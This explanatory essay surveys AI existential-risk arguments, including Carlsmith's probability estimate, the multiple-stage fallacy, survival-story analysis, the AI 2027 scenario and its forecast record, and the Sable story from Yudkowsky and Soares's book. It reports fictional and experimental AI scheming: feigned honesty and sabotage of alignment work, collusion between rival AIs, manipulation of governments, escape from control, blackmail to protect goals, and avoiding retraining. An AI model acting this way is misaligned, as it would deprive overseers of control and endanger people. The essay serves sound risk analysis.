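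In his review, Thorstad asked for a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the leading defenses of instrumental convergence and argues that none establishes a version strong enough for an argument like Carlsmith's. Gallow's results give him some support. But a probability of 0.1% requires far more confidence than gaps in the other side's argument can justify. Anthropic's blackmail experiment makes that confidence hard to maintain, even allowing for its contrived setting.

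Some of the lower estimates depended heavily on the expectation that AI progress would be slow. Wallace gave the feasibility premise only a 10% chance. If that premise were certain and his other numbers stayed the same, his result would rise from about 2% to 17%. Garfinkel's would rise only from 0.4% to about 1.4%, because he also thought developers might find it fairly easy to select for AI systems that don't seek power.

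The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. They thought AI alignment was more likely to be very difficult, but gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into humanity's permanent disempowerment. The disagreement is mainly about how people would respond to a disaster, so AI progress since 2023 does little to settle it.

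Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so the world may never get a large warning. He also predicts that governments would waste one. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and bets that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but points out that the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did much less harm and still changed how people treated nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agrees that such a disaster might be enough to make governments act, but thinks an AI's abilities are very unlikely to fall within so narrow a range.

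### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplied together, those give about a 1.6% chance of passing all six. By the spring of 2016, Trump had passed four. By Silver's numbers, his chance of winning was then 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

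Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to warn that listing many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying can make almost anything look unlikely. The first of three common mistakes is failing to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's advice to "assume that the world was such that every prior stage went through". A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than he looked at the beginning, so his chances in the fifth should go up.

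The second mistake is avoiding high probabilities because they sound overconfident. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*, the markets' 75% implied that Trump had roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, the two stages that remained. The entry adds that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to mislead, since they have learned to distrust any claim with many parts. The third mistake is leaving out other routes to the same result.

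Soares suspects that Carlsmith made these mistakes. If people want to sound reasonably uncertain, their probabilities will average about one half, and an argument with *n* steps will give an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mainly reflects how many steps Carlsmith chose.

Carlsmith checked this by also writing a version with three premises. He gave 65% for feasibility, 35% for alignment difficulty, and 20% for everything after that. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as with six premises. But this is weak evidence in his favor, because he already had the longer version in mind and was trying to make the two agree. Soares also tested himself, giving the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while his quick answers for all six gave 69%. Kokotajlo, who was also worried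 about the fallacy, gave six numbers that multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%.

Dividing an argument into more steps seems to lower the final probability, but not by enough to explain the main disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Even when Soares also uses six steps, his result is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. They disagree about AI and about how people would respond to it.

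Other routes to catastrophe are also unlikely to close the gap. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his six premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, because most stories of AI takeover include all of his premises.

Defenders of the method point out that the multiplication rule is correct. If a disaster requires six things to happen, its probability is the product of their six conditional probabilities. A person who estimates the whole disaster at once can easily forget one of them. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone judging this prediction should certainly break it into steps.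 Splitting an argument also helps people find out where they disagree. Thorstad and Kokotajlo could have argued for a long time about their overall estimates without discovering that two premises accounted for most of the difference.

Listing many alternative routes to doom can cause the opposite error, as the EA Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If someone names ten independent routes and gives each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the true figure for each route were 1%, the total would be less than 10%. Someone reluctant to assign probabilities as low as 1% will therefore overestimate the danger, just as someone reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95% will underestimate it in Carlsmith's calculation.

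Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith makes doom depend on many conditions but lets humanity survive if any one of them fails. He suggests reversing the argument so that survival depends on many conditions. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take alignment seriously. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of meeting all three at 22.5%, and so would think doom much more likely than survival. Soares offers these numbers only as an illustration.

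Carlsmith replied that this result depends on whether humanity needs to meet all three conditions. Competent researchers might solve alignment in less than 20 years, and careless ones might solve an easy version of it. Suppose humanity survives whenever it meets all three conditions, and still has a 30% chance when it does not. Its overall chance of survival is then 22.5% + (77.5% × 30%), or about 46%, which is about twice as high. Critics can likewise ask, for each premise of Carlsmith's own argument, whether the world would be safe if that premise were false.

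### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and ask how it might happen. They begin with a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
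- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: people build it, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

They raise problems for all four. Recent progress and spending on AI count against a technical plateau, and millions of AI systems with only human ability might still be dangerous enough. A ban would require worldwide agreement, even though each country could gain by breaking it. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the conflict that may arise because people intend to control AI.

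Cappelen and colleagues' argument against oversight depends on even small risks building up over a few thousand years. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 years. They also expect developers to respond to each safe system by building a more powerful one, so the yearly risk might not stay small. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the risk never falls close to zero, since AI systems might also become better at making one another safe.

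Doom requires all four kinds of protection to fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom is 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe the 6,561-fold difference between the last two figures as a difference in the chance of survival. They also consider an "alignment fan", who gives technical plateau a 10% chance of working, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of doom is then 90% × 80% × 50% × 60%, or 21.6%.

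From these examples they conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose a person is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful. To keep the chance of doom below 5%, this person must also believe that alignment or oversight would have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity if such AI did appear. This is a useful challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger without saying how humanity would avoid it.

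The 5% and Carlsmith's original figure are probabilities of different outcomes over different periods, so one doesn't confirm the other. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives, which Carlsmith might count as disempowerment.

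Their method also doesn't answer Soares's objection. It starts from ways humanity could survive, but it still treats doom as requiring every protection to fail. Four protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, give a 6.25% chance of doom, the result Soares would predict for anyone moderately uncertain about four steps. Adding a fifth protection with a 50% chance of working would cut it to about 3.1%.

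The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested such an addition, a world with many superintelligent AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the others. He argued that because the list of survival stories may be incomplete, the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that they had missed much. They compared their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. But people know those reasons from experience, and nobody has seen a civilization live alongside superintelligence, so there is less reason to trust the list of survival stories. The resulting estimate is an upper bound only if the four probabilities are right, just as Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound only if his six are.

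The stories also lead to different advice. Someone who relies on oversight should try to prevent every accident, but someone who hopes for a ban has to consider how accidents might affect public opinion. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should also work on ways to turn an accident, or a near miss, into support for a ban. They call this "accident leveraging", and later clarified that it does not mean causing accidents on purpose.

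## AI 2027: machines that speed up their own improvement

Unlike Carlsmith's argument, the best-known recent doomsday scenario depends on an AI that rapidly improves itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its AI research until its systems outperform people at everything. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone in 2030.

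Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors on AI 2027 are Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

### The story

In early 2026 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-1, which is good at coding and makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China has fewer advanced chips, so its government merges the country's AI research into a group led by one company, DeepCent. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the normal pace of OpenBrain's research. Chinese spies steal the model in February.

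Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By June, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

Agent-4 arrives in September, better at AI research than any human but misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only on questions with clear answers, so Agent-4 learned to succeed and to look honest. It treats OpenBrain's written rules the way a chief executive might treat annoying regulations, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

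OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage that work. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

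In *AI 2027*'s "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which soon advises most senior American officials. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. During 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries let AI run huge new industrial zones that make a million robots a month by the end of the year.

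In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a single one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its spreading factories, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

The "slowdown" ending starts with the opposite vote, also 6–4. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts directly, and researchers question copies in isolation until the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its successors are aligned. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and diseases and poverty largely disappear.

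But even in this ending, *AI 2027* leaves a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of the AI. If the committee kept that power permanently, nearly everyone else would lose any say over the future. The authors do not recommend this path. In July 2026 they called for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

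### How the authors produced it

The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and received comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. They added the slowdown ending afterward to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

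When they published the story in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human-level general ability. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AI an even chance of reaching it, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than the best human programmers was 2030. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other single year and still think the milestone will probably come later.

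AI 2027 expresses much more confidence in its forecast through 2026 than in the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. It compares predicting what Agent-4 would do to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. He acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought working through specific possibilities was valuable even if each is unlikely. Since the authors don't expect the exact story to happen, it makes more sense to ask whether its main steps are sound.

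### The intelligence explosion

The idea that drives the story dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

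The explosion in *AI 2027* begins earlier, with AI that is merely useful to AI researchers. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier to measure how much this AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | Most advanced system | Multiplier for research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
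| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one replaces it, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of ordinary progress on algorithms in the first nine months of 2027.

Suppose human researchers would need 24 months to get from an AI that codes better than anyone to one that does all AI research better than anyone. With a constant multiplier of 4, the work would take six months. But the multiplier should rise as the AI improves. If it is 4 for the first third of the work, 8 for the second and 16 for the last, the three parts would take two months, one month and half a month, for a total of three and a half months.

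Now suppose that six of the original 24 months are spent waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, and that AI cannot shorten this wait. If AI does the other 18 months of work at 16 times human speed, the job takes 6 + 18/16, or about 7.1 months. The real multiplier is then 24/7.1, or about 3.4. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 4, because the six months of waiting would remain. In general, if a fraction *b* of the work cannot go any faster, the multiplier can never exceed 1/*b*.

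Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, applies similar reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time on other work that has to keep pace with their code, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The multipliers in *AI 2027* already include the time that experiments take, which is partly why an enormous workforce of Agent-3 programmers makes research only four times as fast. A later multiplier of 50 is possible only if at least 98% of the original research time can be shortened. AI could reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by choosing them so well that researchers need far fewer, but this takes good judgment as well as fast coding.

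Progress also depends on the supply of chips. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which grows at only its usual rate in the story. When research on algorithms is ten times as fast as normal, total progress is therefore about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast.

### The timeline model

AI 2027 relies partly on METR's measurements of time horizons to estimate when coding will be automated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and then about every four months.

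In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main targets was the assumption, in one version of the model, that each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take only 4/0.1, or 40 months. The model therefore predicts an infinite time horizon within three and a half years, whether AI can initially do an hour of work or only a second. Titotal argued that neither the data nor the forecasters' reasoning justified such a curve, and that a graph the forecasters had shared did not match their own model.

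The authors conceded much of this. In July 2025 they moved their median date for automated coding a year and a half later, and in December they corrected the graph. That month they also released a new model, which predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would.

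Even FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the original timeline forecast, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted. Titotal's critique shows that the original model was poor support for 2027, but not that the date was wrong.

### Would research keep getting faster?

Thorstad, who gave a very low estimate in his review of Carlsmith's argument, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and points out that enormous increases in computing power have often produced much smaller improvements in what computers can do.

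The disagreement is partly about whether AI speeds up research faster than further improvements get harder. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research. If each round also requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the rounds take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into four years. If each round instead requires three times as much work, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, so AI still improves itself but without an explosion.

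*AI 2027* accepts that an explosion would eventually run out. In one of its examples, a multiplier of 100 halves the cost of training a given model every few days, but only five to ten times before progress levels off. The scenario needs a burst of progress large enough to produce systems people cannot supervise. Thorstad's evidence is strongest against growth that continues for a long time, and weaker against a few years of ordinary progress packed into several months.

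The researcher Ege Erdil has argued in earlier essays that research depends on computing power and real-world experience as well as thinking. In November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. This forecast is much slower than that of Kokotajlo and his colleagues, but 20% is still a substantial chance for something about two years away.

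### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. A new capability becomes useful only after people build products around it, and organizations then have to change their habits, rules and buildings. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners first had to redesign them.

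Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An extremely capable AI may still be unable to do much harm if people limit what it can access. They expect companies to keep control through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutoffs, and they expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

Defenders of *AI 2027* have a good reply to the objection that AI will be adopted slowly, at least for the first half of the story. OpenBrain uses AI inside its own laboratory, where the people who build the tools also use them, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Slow adoption is a much bigger problem for the second half, in which governments hand over military planning to AI within months and the robot economy grows from almost nothing to a million robots a month in about a year.

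On control, the two sides disagree about what institutions will do under pressure. OpenBrain could have stopped Agent-4 by ceasing to use it when the warnings appeared, but the committee keeps using it because it fears China. When China later offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Narayanan and Kapoor describe precautions that would probably defeat Agent-4 if people insisted on them, but *AI 2027* suggests that companies in a race are unlikely to insist.

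### The forecast against events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the events the story describes for that year were on schedule. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The leading American companies were within two months of one another, whereas the story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

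AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. One sign of this was a randomized trial by METR, in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

The authors' grade for their own forecast depends partly on the method they choose. Coding time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve they had published. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the overall result from about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. At 65%, the explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the authors thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it by roughly another year.

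Progress then sped up. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for the best model then measured. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. Kokotajlo also moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

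The most important evidence about research speed came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

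In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

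This update is the closest the authors have come to grading their predictions for 2026, and it relies heavily on METR's assessment. Outsiders can check only part of that assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the authors' other calculations extend trends in how much AI company staff say AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had judged a survey of this kind at Anthropic to be weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

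METR's latest time-horizon report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed result. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours at 50% reliability on a new set of harder tasks. A central version of the *AI 2027* timeline model had predicted about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. At the current pace, public models would need almost eight more months to reach 120 hours even at 50% reliability. The comparison is imperfect because METR has changed its tasks and companies may have better models that they haven't released. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that events are five months ahead of the scenario.

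Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

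These failures matter because the jump in *AI 2027* from automated coding in March to automated research in August depends on AI learning what the scenario calls research taste, the ability to decide what is worth studying and which experiments to run. Companies can train a model to code by automatically checking whether its programs work, but it may take months to find out whether a research topic was a good choice. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop research from getting faster still.

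AI 2027 therefore deserves considerable credit for its central technical prediction, made in April 2025, that AI would start to speed up AI research substantially in 2026. The best available evidence indicates that it has. Nobody knows whether research will reach 10 or 50 times its normal pace, because nobody has seen a speedup anywhere near that large.

### The steps that nobody has observed

An accurate forecast of research speed does not confirm AI 2027's claims about Agent-4's goals. Experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test show that models will sometimes harm people to protect a goal, but no one has caught an AI secretly training its successor to be loyal to it. The breakouts of summer 2026 don't match the scenario well either. AI 2027 predicts that a misaligned AI would probably stay in its data center, where it could gain power by being useful, rather than risk alerting people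 by escaping.

The outcome of the story depends heavily on whether people can read what AI systems are thinking. Agent-3 and Agent-4 stop reasoning in English and use long lists of numbers that humans cannot interpret. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first automated AI researchers still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

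The takeover also requires several governments to trust AI with their armies, and rival AI systems to cooperate secretly against both countries. There is little evidence about whether either would happen. In the race ending, people have probably lost control for good by the end of 2027. This permanent disempowerment comes two and a half years before the AI kills them, when they are about to become very rich.

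Extinction needs a further reason, and AI 2027 gives the same one as the paperclip argument. That motive is possible, but Consensus-1 does not have to kill everyone to keep its power. In the scenario, it even preserves scans of its victims' brains and creates humanlike creatures that approve of its work. An AI with slightly different leftover goals might just as easily keep real people.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, doubts that the killing would succeed. He argues that a world that could make such weapons would also have far better defenses than today's. His objection works only if some capable AI systems are still helping people, and in the race ending none are. Researchers at RAND have examined the separate question of whether biological weapons could reach everyone.

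## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, every person on Earth will die. In *AI 2027*, a committee vote decides whether humanity survives, but Yudkowsky and Soares think no vote would help once a superintelligence exists.

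*More Was Possible*, Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*, recounts that Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence and soon came to fear the result. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

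The book's claim begins with "if", so it needs no date for superintelligence, and mistakes in the *AI 2027* timeline don't weaken it.

### The argument

The case has five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them.
2. Training gives these systems drives that only resemble the ones their developers intended.
3. A superintelligence with such drives would have no use for people.
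4. If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
5. Humanity would not get a second try.

AI developers run a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model behaves well, and they can do this without understanding what the numbers mean. The book calls such models "grown, not crafted", unlike a car, whose designers know what each part is for. *IABIED Book Review* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can reliably give an AI any goal, so it makes no difference who builds it. This worries them more than the danger in Bostrom's paperclip story, where programmers choose a bad goal.

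Their claim about drives rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. Those drives used to have much the same effect. Later, people invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, and they kept using both after they understood evolution.

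The book illustrates this with a fictional chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. Mink develops a drive that delighted users partly satisfy, much as berries partly satisfy a taste for sugar. Once Mink is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants, it might replace people with puppets that produce gibberish. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody could predict the details, because the link between what an AI was trained for and what it wants is too complicated.

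*IABIED Book Review* adds a real example that the book leaves out. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin. Putting the coin in random places during training helps correct the mistake, but this works only if developers notice the problem and the AI doesn't try to avoid retraining. A capable AI with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid it, as Bostrom argued.

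Such an AI would have no use for people, for the same reason the paperclip maximizer has none. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this indifference with people's lack of interest in whether their houses contain a prime number of stones.

The last premise compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test only in conditions that resemble space and often cannot repair after launch. Adler's review of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers did not perfectly anticipate what it would encounter. Similarly, developers can test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but they cannot safely test how it would behave if it were strong enough to do so.

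### Sable

The middle part of the book is a story. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as only one example of how disaster might happen, as Astral Codex Ten notes in its review. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable (SuperSummary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Galvanic's engineers leave Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours about a large set of math problems. A new technique has made Sable far more capable than earlier models, and it has aims that Galvanic did not intend.

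Sable escapes the company's control and gradually gains power. It then spreads an engineered disease that causes cancer, and the pandemic comes in several waves. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, its first targets are AI researchers. The story also includes microscopic machines as strong as diamond. Unlike Sotala's classic takeover, the story ends in human extinction.

Some of Sable's abilities were beyond existing AI when the book came out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story changed several of them to make Sable more like current systems. In the book, for example, Sable can reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which AI in Context considered plausible for real models within a few years.

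The sudden jump in ability has attracted more criticism. Prometheus Root, a website, calls the new technique behind it a plot device, and says it is at least as plausible that people would gradually give AI more control of the economy because it was useful. This criticism weakens Sable as a forecast, but Yudkowsky and Soares never asked readers to believe the story's details.

### Losing to a stronger player

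Yudkowsky and Soares do ask readers to believe the story's ending. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, compares a superintelligence to Stockfish 17, a chess program. They could not predict Stockfish's moves in a game against them, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win.

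The chess engine Stockfish can be nearly certain to win even though any particular sequence of winning moves is very unlikely. In the same way, human extinction could be probable even if Sable's story is not.

The chess engine Stockfish 14 is far stronger than an amateur player such as titotal. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal estimates having about a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, who had a rating of 2853. Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549. The standard formula for the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where *D* is the difference in ratings. Titotal's odds against Carlsen imply a rating of about 1100, which gives titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish. Such figures are crude when the gap is this large, but Stockfish would almost certainly win.

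However, chess suits a superior mind unusually well. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board and start with the same pieces, and moves take effect at once.

In the real world, much of the important information is hidden or too uncertain to calculate. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the argument that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller benefits, because errors grow the further ahead a prediction reaches. If a forecast's errors double every three days, an AI that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely could see only about 30 days further, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. But a takeover might not need long forecasts, since a superintelligence could watch events and change its plans, as human generals do.

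Building factories and power stations and running experiments also takes time, however clever the planner is. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that physics tightly constrains how anyone can produce energy, so even a superintelligence would probably build something that people had at least considered. These delays would help people only if they knew that something was wrong.

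Humans would also start with control of armies, factories, money and the power supply, while a new AI might control nothing. In chess, this is like Stockfish starting without some of its pieces. An extra queen and rook would greatly improve an amateur's chances, and titotal played such games to find out how much material makes up for a lack of skill.

Grace doubts that intelligence usually beats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. On this view, we should not expect an AI slightly smarter than a person to outperform a whole society.

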